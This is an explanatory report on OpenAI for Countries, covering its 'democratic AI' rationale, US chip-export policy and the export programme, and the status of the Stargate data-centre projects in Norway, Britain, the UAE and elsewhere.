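# OpenAI for Countries: sovereign AI partnerships and Stargate projects outside the United States

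## What OpenAI offers governments and its argument for democratic AI

OpenAI for Countries, launched on 7 May 2025, is a programme of partnerships between national governments and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The company offers to help a government build data centres in its own country, to adapt ChatGPT to the country's language and public services, and to support local firms, all in coordination with the US government. The programme is an offshoot of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States, and some of the largest foreign projects also use the Stargate name. By December 2026 the agreements ranged from a computing campus in Abu Dhabi to a memorandum with Chile's science ministry about training civil servants.

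OpenAI gives both a commercial and a political reason for the programme. It argues that much of the world will end up using either American or Chinese AI, and that people will be freer if they use American AI. The US government holds a similar view and has based an export scheme on it.

### The offer

OpenAI (2025) listed five parts of a partnership in its launch announcement. It would help a partner country build secure data centres at home, so that the country could keep its data there and new industries could grow around them. It would provide citizens with a customized ChatGPT, in their own language and adapted to their culture, for uses such as health care and education. It would keep developing the security controls on its models, including physical protection for the buildings where they run. It would raise a national start-up fund with the partner, using local capital and OpenAI's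 own. The partner would also invest in expanding Stargate.

Suppliers do not normally ask customers to invest in their other projects, as OpenAI asked partner governments to do. OpenAI said the money would sustain American leadership in AI and enlarge a network that would benefit all partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* took this as evidence that the plan was for cooperation under US leadership, with little interest in European independence. Three weeks after the launch, however, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a speech in Malaysia that the programme would help countries determine their own future (Fortune, 2025). Both descriptions fit the launch announcement, in which OpenAI promised partners sovereignty over their data and Washington continued leadership.

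OpenAI's target for the first phase was ten projects with individual countries or regions. It set no deadline or minimum project size, so it could meet the target with small projects and at any time.

OpenAI for Countries was modeled on Stargate, which OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX had announced less than four months earlier, in January 2025. Stargate aimed to invest up to $500 billion in US infrastructure by 2029, and construction had begun in Abilene, Texas. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, traced the foreign version to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where several governments told the company that they wanted their own Stargate.

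Lehane was the programme's public face at first. George Osborne, a former British chancellor of the exchequer, later became its head. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, describes how Osborne courted Canada as a site for data centres. A separate programme, OpenAI for Government, sells to public agencies inside the United States.

Lehane said from the beginning that the deals would differ. He told the news site Axios that some countries might want only a model for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) on one particular task. The deals have varied widely. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Chile's memorandum of November 2026 provides for exploring AI in the science ministry's paperwork, training civil servants and mentoring start-ups. Constantin reports that it is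 not binding and commits nobody to invest or buy. Of the five original offers, the memorandum includes some support for start-ups, but no fund, and leaves out the data centre, the national ChatGPT and the investment in Stargate.

### What OpenAI means by "democratic AI"

OpenAI's launch announcement defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect "long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples: people should be free to choose how they work with AI and direct it, governments should not use AI to amass control, and companies should compete in a free market.

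These examples don't include elections, courts, a free press or any other test of how a partner country governs itself. The definition concerns what people do with the technology, so an unelected government can in principle qualify, and the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, became a partner within weeks. The promise not to amass control binds the government that signs the deal, but OpenAI's announcement contained no procedure for checking whether a partner kept it and no penalty for breaking it. When Axios raised the point, Lehane replied that the company wanted to protect individual freedoms. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* also noted that people in the United States and elsewhere disagree about what the term means.

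Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the idea before the programme existed, in a July 2024 Washington Post opinion piece on who would control the future of AI. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench their power, and that there was no third option. Among other things, he asked the US government for a clear policy on exporting AI systems and building them abroad.

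OpenAI turned this into a detailed proposal in March 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. It proposed three tiers of countries for chip exports. Countries that committed to democratic AI principles would have the easiest access. Those with a record of letting American chips leak to China would face stricter conditions, and China and a small group of states aligned with it would get none. Easier access to chips is a firmer incentive to commit to those principles than anything in the launch announcement two months later.

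OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a June paper addressed partly to Europe, shifts from promoting democratic AI to promoting American AI. OpenAI compares AI to the financial system that the United States and Europe built together, and warns that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. But it describes the purpose of building so much infrastructure as basing the world's AI on "American rather than PRC technology". These aims differ because a French or Korean model could meet every part of OpenAI's definition of democratic AI, while a secret police force could use an American model for undemocratic ends.

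### The argument about China

Put together from these documents and from the writing of others who favour exports, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most countries will build on either American or Chinese AI.
2. Where the supplier comes from affects how governments and citizens use the technology.
3. Early choices of infrastructure are hard to reverse.
4. So the United States should supply its partners quickly, while they are still choosing.

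Many governments are trying to avoid choosing between the United States and China as suppliers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria among the "swing states" with strong reasons to hedge between the two. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) describes a regional alternative, an open-source model that Chile's national AI centre launched in February 2026. The model uses data collected in Latin America to counter the American slant of existing models. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, said that the region was now at the table and "not on the menu".

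OpenAI can fairly reply that Chile's next science minister signed with it nine months after that launch, so a regional model evidently did not remove the wish for an American partner. Lehane had also claimed only that a large portion of the world would build on democratic AI. The two-supplier picture describes hardware fairly well, because the most advanced processors depend on US technology and often need a US export licence (government permission to ship controlled goods to a given buyer). It describes software badly, because a country can assemble its applications from many sources, run several models on the same machines, and replace one model without changing the others.

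The claim about the supplier's origin is weakest for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Users abroad have adopted them. In November 2025, for example, AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Once such a model runs on a server in Singapore, Alibaba does not see users' questions, cannot switch the model off and has no control over what its new owners train it to answer. A ministry could retrain the model to discuss Tiananmen Square or use it to sort dissidents' emails, and the model's Chinese origin does not determine either choice.

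This objection has two limits. First, most users never retrain a model, so it keeps the developer's choices about what it will discuss. Second, OpenAI has more control over a hosted service than over a download. If OpenAI runs the model, it can refuse a use, watch for abuse and cut off a government that breaks its terms, but nobody can enforce terms on a file that has already been copied. This second point is probably the company's best answer. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, extends it to law, arguing that a health ministry that buys American tools gets vendors who answer to US courts and products built for audit. But the service's origin matters because the supplier controls it, and a government seeking sovereign AI, meaning AI over which the state has some control, would want to reduce the supplier's control. OpenAI has also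 released open-weight models, and it can't supervise their use any more than Alibaba can supervise the use of its own.

The Examiner piece calls a country's choice of AI supplier "nearly impossible to reverse" once it has built its hospitals or power grid on one system, and OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that "infrastructure is destiny". Such lock-in is plausible for data centres, which need land, grid connections and long power contracts, and whose operators train their staff on particular hardware. It is less plausible for a chatbot subscription, because a ministry that has taught its clerks to write prompts can move them to another company's model with modest retraining. OpenAI's newer agreements, like the Chilean one, lean towards training and adoption, so the lock-in argument applies least to them.

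OpenAI could answer that habits and connected databases bind an administration as firmly as physical infrastructure does. Abu Dhabi signed four further deals with the company in November 2026, covering areas including permits and investments, and a government that issues permits through one firm's model will not replace it casually. If so, a careful buyer has every reason to go slowly and keep two suppliers, which is the hedging that IFP describes and the opposite of what OpenAI recommends. IFP also warns that importers may see attempts at long-term strategic partnership as coercive.

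The remaining argument is for speed. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht argues that the United States can win customers now that it would have to fight for later, because China is still ramping up production. He adds that competing through trade is preferable to competing through war. But chips exported quickly may end up in China, and a government can waste diplomatic effort on sales that would have happened without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) raise the second objection in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urging the administration to treat exports as statecraft and stop approving whatever deals industry wants anyway. OpenAI is not a neutral adviser, since, as Axios observed, its enormous investments may pay off only if it expands abroad. It would therefore recommend speed even if China were not a threat, though that does not make the argument wrong.

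The four steps therefore support a narrower conclusion than OpenAI draws. There is a fair case for the United States to supply chips and hosted services to governments that will accept conditions on their use, but only a weak one for American supply in general, with the conditions left vague.

### From the Diffusion Rule to country-by-country deals

Every large data centre in the programme needs advanced chips, and the US government decides who may have them. Lehane said at the launch that OpenAI would work with the government to determine where it could deploy its technology.

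US rules on chip exports were about to change at the time. On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration had published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. About eighteen close allies would have had broad exemptions. Most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, which approved data-centre operators could partly avoid. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, would have remained barred from buying them. OpenAI's three-tier proposal of March 2025 revised this scheme to give more weight to a country's willingness to commit to principles.

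The Trump administration adopted neither version. In May 2025, the month OpenAI for Countries launched, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in the regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

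Deals with individual countries replaced a worldwide formula. Under a recent one, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for the national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres that US companies operate there. In return, Qatar accepted security requirements, including controls on remote access and checks on customers. The published terms contain nothing resembling OpenAI's democratic principles.

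The November regulation follows a similar pattern. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Commerce sees a raised risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the department skipped the usual period for advance comment. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they meet reporting rules, so a Brazilian firm building a national data centre must apply for a licence that an American firm building in Brazil can avoid. This gives a company in OpenAI's position an advantage. It also gives Brazil and Indonesia, two of IFP's swing states, another reason to wonder how much control an American partnership leaves them. The requirement also covers Malaysia, where Kwon had spoken of countries determining their own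 future.

### The American AI Exports Program and its new name

The US restricts chip exports, but it also promotes sales of American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", which covers every layer from chips to applications. The Commerce Department had until 21 October 2025 to establish a programme, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

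The department's call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Companies had to apply as consortia, each led by an "anchor member" and offering a package that covered hardware, data, models, security and applications. The Federal Register notice bars foreign companies from being anchor members but lets them join as ordinary members within limits. Companies controlled by "countries of concern" are ineligible. Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm advising clients on the notice, concluded that its design would push American companies and their partners, perhaps even those that never applied, away from Chinese AI products.

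Allied governments had already been asking what role their own industries would have. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, criticized officials in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) for describing the stack as a single set of options that the United States puts together and other countries buy from. ITIF argued that American companies already work with foreign ones whenever it makes them more competitive, so Commerce should bring allies in as partners.

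*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (International Trade Administration, 2026) reports 78 applications. On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that American commercial diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", despite ITIF's objection, and that chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. The finance could be considerable, since the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, had more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity. From 30 November companies could also apply for support on a single overseas deal, supplying only the layers needed for that deal.

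When OpenAI introduced its Chilean partnership the day after the November announcement, it called itself "an anchor partner" of the renamed "American SI Exports Program". SI stands for Super Intelligence, which Trump made the federal government's preferred term for AI in an order he signed on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but here it is just a new name for AI.

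The SI Exports Program is the AI export programme under a new name. Stan identifies it as the programme that carries out Executive Order 14320, and IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) gives it the same application window and the same 78 applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote to its November regulation that it now writes "SI" wherever it would have written "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still using "AI", so both names are likely to stay in use.

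OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner", a term Constantin repeats in her report on Chile. This is presumably the same role as the programme's "anchor member", which organizes and leads a consortium. IANS counts 19 anchor companies behind the 33 groups, with several companies leading more than one group. The role brings diplomatic backing, faster handling of licence applications and better access to loans. It brings no contract, as IANS points out, and no foreign government has to choose OpenAI's package. In Chile, the federal support backs a memorandum under which nobody has yet agreed to buy anything.

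Still, the designation changes what "in coordination with the US government" means. In May 2025 it meant that OpenAI intended to consult Washington about where it could work. Eighteen months later, the Commerce Department was promoting American AI packages to foreign ministries while one of its bureaus decided which of their countries could receive the chips.

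## Data centres abroad: what was announced and what was built

OpenAI announced two Stargate projects in Europe in 2025, one in Norway and one in Britain. As of late November 2026, neither was running any chips. Microsoft had rented the Norwegian capacity that OpenAI had planned to use, and OpenAI had paused the British project before anyone applied for planning permission at its only named site.

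Announcements tend to blur four stages of a data-centre project:

1. A memorandum of understanding, which usually binds neither side to spend or build.
2. A named site, for which the developer may still need planning permission and a grid connection.
3. A signed capacity contract, in which a customer (the off-taker) commits to rent computing power for some years. Banks lend against that commitment.
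4. Chips in operation.

OpenAI's statements about the Norwegian and British projects did not oblige it to rent any capacity. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the company wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", and in Britain it said it would "explore offtake".

The last column below gives the date each status was current. If that is also the announcement date, the project's status may have changed since.

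| Country | Announced | Main partner | Promised capacity | Stage reached | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | July 2025 | Nscale, Aker | 230 MW; 100,000 chips by end of 2026 | Under construction; Microsoft holds the capacity contract | November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | September 2025 | Nscale, Nvidia | 8,000 chips, later up to 31,000 | Named site; OpenAI paused the project | October 2026 |
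| India | February 2026 | Tata Consultancy Services | 100 MW, with room to grow to 1 GW | Tata named OpenAI as first customer | February 2026 |
| South Korea | October 2025 | Samsung, SK | Two data centres, starting at 20 MW | Letters of intent | October 2025 |
| Argentina | October 2025 | Sur Energy | Up to 500 MW | Letter of intent | October 2025 |
| Australia | December 2025 | NextDC | Sydney campus of about 550 MW | Memorandum with a named site | December 2025 |
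| Germany | September 2025 | SAP | 4,000 chips | Plan to expand an existing cloud service | September 2025 |
| Japan | February 2025 | SoftBank | None specified | Joint venture selling AI to businesses | November 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | G42 | 1 GW, the first 200 MW in 2026 | Redesign under way after Iranian attacks | December 2026 |

These projects differ in size, purpose and how firmly OpenAI committed to them. Argentina's would cost up to $25 billion, but it rested on a letter of intent in which OpenAI was again only a possible buyer of the capacity. In South Korea OpenAI was also looking for a supplier, since Samsung and SK make the memory chips that Stargate needs in the United States. The Japanese venture is older than OpenAI for Countries and sells software to companies. Of the projects outside Europe and the Gulf, India's came closest to a firm order for capacity.

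### Stargate Norway

Nscale is a London neocloud, a company that builds data centres mainly to rent out AI chips. On 31 July 2025 it announced Stargate Norway with OpenAI and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor. The site is at Kvandal, near the Arctic port of Narvik. Nscale (2025) gave cheap electricity as a main reason for choosing it, because the region has abundant hydropower, few local users and limited lines to carry the surplus elsewhere. The partners planned 230 megawatts of capacity, hoped to add another 290, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia AI chips (GPUs) by the end of 2026.

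At the launch, Nscale and Aker committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 megawatts, under a tenth of the advertised capacity. They said the site could grow tenfold "as customer contracts are secured", so most of the campus depended on customers who had not yet signed. OpenAI was the only one they named.

OpenAI wanted roughly half of Stargate Norway's 230 megawatts, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz, but it never agreed on terms with Nscale. Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 more chips there, from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation.

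OpenAI replied that its Norwegian plans were going ahead and that it would rent the computing power from Microsoft. This made financial sense because OpenAI had agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, and what it rents in Narvik through Microsoft counts towards that sum. A lease from Nscale would have been an additional commitment. OpenAI did not say how much Norwegian capacity it would use or when it would start, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Stargate Norway is left. The campus may end up serving mostly Microsoft's other customers.

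Construction continued, but Nscale and Microsoft moved the completion date beyond 2026 so that they could install the newer chips. An Nscale spokesperson called this a "deliberate decision" in National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*. By September 2026 the contractor Hent was under contract for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reported that work had begun and that Hent was due to finish in 2027. It still named OpenAI as the customer, five months after Microsoft had stepped in. On 23 November, *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partner in northern Norway was preparing to install tens of thousands of processors. By then, the original target of 100,000 by the end of the year could no longer be met.

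### Stargate UK

OpenAI and the British government signed a memorandum in July 2025. They agreed to explore uses of AI in public services, to develop the country's own AI capability and to work together on security research. OpenAI called the commitments "non-binding".

OpenAI then announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, at the time of President Trump's state visit. It said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would explore renting up to 8,000 GPUs from Nscale in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. The chips would run OpenAI's models inside Britain for customers who need their data to stay under British jurisdiction, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. The only site OpenAI named was Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside.

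Little of the money announced around the same time as Stargate UK was for the project itself. Technology companies pledged a combined £31 billion alongside a wider US-UK agreement. The investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion to a site at Blyth, in the same region as OpenAI's project. The North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* lists the two separately. The authority described a further £20 billion only as potential investment. OpenAI never disclosed what Stargate UK would cost.

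The Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of the British project's size. If 230 megawatts serve 100,000 chips, each chip needs about 2.3 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. Britain's first 8,000 chips would then need about 18 megawatts, and all 31,000 about 71. This assumes that the whole Norwegian capacity was for those chips and that the British ones would draw the same power, though newer generations draw more. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*. That is about 65 times the estimate for the first British phase. An 18-megawatt data centre could handle some sensitive government work, but it is small by industry standards.

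OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. The first chips might have arrived in the first quarter of that year. OpenAI said it would proceed when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* found no planning application or data-centre construction at Cobalt Park.

The complaint about energy has substance. Industrial electricity in Britain costs more than four times as much as in the United States or Norway, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Connecting a data centre to the grid takes three to eight years, while building one takes less than two. Microsoft later met the same problem with a different Nscale data centre, a £2 billion project it had backed at Loughton in Essex. It withdrew in October 2026. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*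 (Ingham, 2026) reports that grid power for the site had been delayed to the 2030s.

But British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, and electricity is a modest part of the cost of AI computing. If 18 megawatts ran all year and power cost $200 more per megawatt-hour in Britain than in Norway, the difference would be about $32 million a year. At the price of Narvik's first phase, $1 billion for 20 megawatts, building 18 megawatts would cost about $900 million. Five years of higher electricity costs would add roughly a sixth to that. A company that could put its chips anywhere would go elsewhere to save that much, but the purpose of Stargate UK was to have them in Britain.

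The complaint about regulation, which mainly concerned copyright, is weaker. The government had wanted to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, but after protests from musicians and publishers it backed away from that plan in March 2026 without settling on another. The Next Web argues that operating in Britain could expose OpenAI to stricter British rules. But OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run models, and the dispute was about training them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the explanation "laughable" because the rest of Europe has similar copyright disputes.

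OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. It had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion and was preparing to go public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) connects the pause to cuts in OpenAI's spending plans. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, told Computer Weekly that the stated concerns were real but "unlikely to be the whole story". He thought OpenAI might also be pressing ministers for clearer support.

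Within a week of the British pause, it emerged that OpenAI had no direct lease in Narvik, Norway, either, although power there is cheap and British copyright law does not apply. Other companies accepted British conditions. QTS, the Blackstone-owned developer at Blyth, reaffirmed its plans, according to Place North East's *QTS doubles down as OpenAI pauses North East data centre ambitions*. Reluctance to sign new long leases probably explains most of OpenAI's retreat in both countries. Energy prices may explain why it still wanted computing power in Norway, through Microsoft, but made no such arrangement for Britain.

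OpenAI had not announced a revival of Stargate UK by late October 2026. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes investment pledges linked to the US-UK agreement as abandoned, a stronger word than OpenAI's "pausing". Talks on that agreement had resumed in February, but Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules were still in dispute. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project, as summarized in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026). A prospective tenant can leave site surveys to the developer, but a government counting on the project might have expected OpenAI to do more.

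### Who borrows and who carries the risk

OpenAI was to be a tenant in Norway and Britain. In this arrangement, the developer raises the money, builds the data centres, buys the chips and recovers its costs from rent. The tenant's signature is valuable because lenders then know where the rent will come from.

Nscale and Aker first put their own equity into the Narvik data centre. In September 2025 Aker also invested $285 million in Nscale, in cash and the land for the data centre, in exchange for a 9.3% stake. Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) still called OpenAI an anchor customer. In May 2026, a month after Microsoft's new contract, lenders committed $790 million, according to The Next Web's *Nscale secures $790m financing for Narvik AI data centre* (2026). They could lend the same amount again for a further 115 megawatts, but had not promised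 to. One of the lenders was Eksfin, Norway's state export-finance agency, so Norwegian taxpayers carry some of the risk.

A prospective customer that leaves before signing, as OpenAI did, owes nothing for the capacity, and the developer has to find another customer or stop building. If a customer leaves after signing, the developer's loss depends on the penalties in the contract and on how much rent it can charge someone else for the chips, which age quickly. Nscale has not published the length or conditions of the Narvik loan.

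Microsoft's arrival protected Narvik's investors but left them dependent on another large customer. The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reports that Nscale had contracts worth about $103 billion by September 2026, after revenue of $33 million in all of 2025. A single agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made up $45 billion of the total. Nvidia was in talks to invest about $2 billion in Nscale, which had contracted for some 194,000 Nvidia chips, so Nvidia would be helping to finance its own sales. If Nscale's tenants withdrew, Nvidia could lose both its investment and a buyer.

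Microsoft was also becoming more selective. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that in November, weeks after it left Loughton, the company declined an option to more than double another data-centre contract with Nscale. Neither decision cancels the Narvik lease, but they show how little a developer can rely on customers to take up optional capacity.

OpenAI's plans had shrunk in the meantime. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* compares its earlier promise of $1.4 trillion for infrastructure with a newer forecast of $600 billion by 2030. The fall is less steep than it looks because the figures cover different periods. Altman had spoken of spending the larger sum over about eight years. The $250 billion Azure contract is still very large relative to the new total. With that much already promised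 to one supplier, OpenAI has good reason to use its existing contracts before it signs leases in Narvik or North Tyneside.

### Agreements without data centres

Many of the programme's partnerships require no construction. Estonia agreed in early 2025 to bring ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, into its secondary schools. It began that September with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and also trained their teachers. Greece signed a memorandum in September 2025 for a start-up support programme and a school pilot that includes teacher training. Malta's free subscriptions and Chile's memorandum followed in 2026.

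Such agreements need no export licence, grid connection or bank loan, and OpenAI can start on them within months. They also require little commitment at signing. Constantin reports that in Chile, the partners have yet to settle what each will provide, and that a joint team will set the goals and draft a first work plan. Chile already had a national AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries, so it may be hard to tell later what the partnership added.

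Estonia's partnership has delivered the most so far. OpenAI said in January 2026 that ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers there, a national scale in a country of about 1.4 million people. That figure measures access rather than learning. To find out whether pupils learn more, OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford University set out to follow about 20,000 of them over time. A fair test would compare them with similar pupils who did not have the tool, but Estonia has few such pupils because the rollout covered whole year groups.

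## Stargate UAE: chip exports, security and human rights

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, was the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries and is the program's largest project to have started construction. As of mid-November 2026, its first phase was still due to open by the end of the year, and the partners had not announced that any chips were operating.

### Who builds, operates and uses the campus

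During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles. Stargate UAE is to take up 1 gigawatt of it, almost as much as OpenAI's campus in Abilene. The project's first phase is 200 megawatts.

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), published on the Emirati president's website. Nvidia supplies the GB300 chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. He also chairs MGX, a fund that helped found Stargate in the United States and bought shares in OpenAI in its October 2024 funding round. OpenAI did not disclose the size of that stake. The sheikh therefore has interests in both the company building the cluster and one of its operators.

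According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. These companies could serve customers within 2,000 miles, where nearly half the world's population lives. The Emirati state is also an intended user. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models.

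In return, the UAE agreed to pay for data centres in America. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* mentions promised Emirati investment in the US Stargate sites but gives no sum. The White House described a commitment to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

Construction began in 2025, and the opening date has not officially changed. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave it as the end of the year. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* repeated 2026 in late October, as did IT Business Net's newswire item *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) on 17 November. The project was then six weeks from its deadline, though further along than Norway's was when that project lost its opening date.

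### Chips, G42 and China

American officials worried about G42 long before OpenAI worked with it. The company used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group, and held shares in Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The company had already promised to remove its Chinese hardware, and in February it said its investment fund had sold all its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

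G42 gave up something of value, which suggests that offering access to American chips can secure concessions. The divestment is harder to judge because Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees, reportedly took over the fund. G42's exit from China may therefore not have ended the sheikh's interests there.

G42 or another buyer could divert computing power to China by reselling the chips or by renting them to a Chinese customer over the internet. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the risk of resale in 2025, pointing out that the chips come in racks weighing about two tons, which an inspector can simply count. Counting works well for a known building full of GB300s, but it doesn't address renting, because the racks stay where they are. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that G42's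 computing power could be rented to Beijing.

To control who rents computing power at the campus, the US and UAE governments agreed in May 2025 to strengthen "Know-Your-Customer" rules, which require cloud providers to establish who their customers are. The checks may miss a Chinese firm that rents through a subsidiary or front company, and outsiders cannot see how well they work.

The US government has also weakened its own argument that chips sent to the UAE could be diverted to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 chip for China. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the licences that followed, although the records list those chips as not yet shipped. A Chinese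 company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to smuggle one from Abu Dhabi. However, the new policy does not cover the more advanced GB300 chips planned for Stargate UAE, so the objection still applies to them.

### From licences to a list of approved companies

In November 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department licensed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, about a third of the roughly 100,000 that the first phase is designed for. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) that the decision reflected confidence between the two governments. Readers cannot verify that confidence from the statement. Even the Middle East Institute's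 *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo in favour of Gulf computing partnerships, raised the idea of publishing the requirements.

Eight months later, the department replaced most of this licensing with a list of buyers. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), in force since 10 July 2026, whether an AI chip needs a licence to enter the country depends on who is buying it.

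| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| OpenAI, Oracle and six other US companies | No licence |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed; the department intends to review applications favourably |
| Other buyers | Licence needed |

G42 and Core42 can keep their status by becoming "U.S. companies" before the deadline; otherwise, they must apply to retain it. The rule does not define "U.S. companies", according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis. Within days of the rule, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. If a minority sale were enough,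 Sheikh Tahnoon could keep control of a company that the U.S. government treats as American.

The department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investment in the United States and its export controls as reasons for the change. Freifeld (2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*) adds that the UAE is the only member of its new, favoured country group that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*) found it unclear what the United States got in return. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

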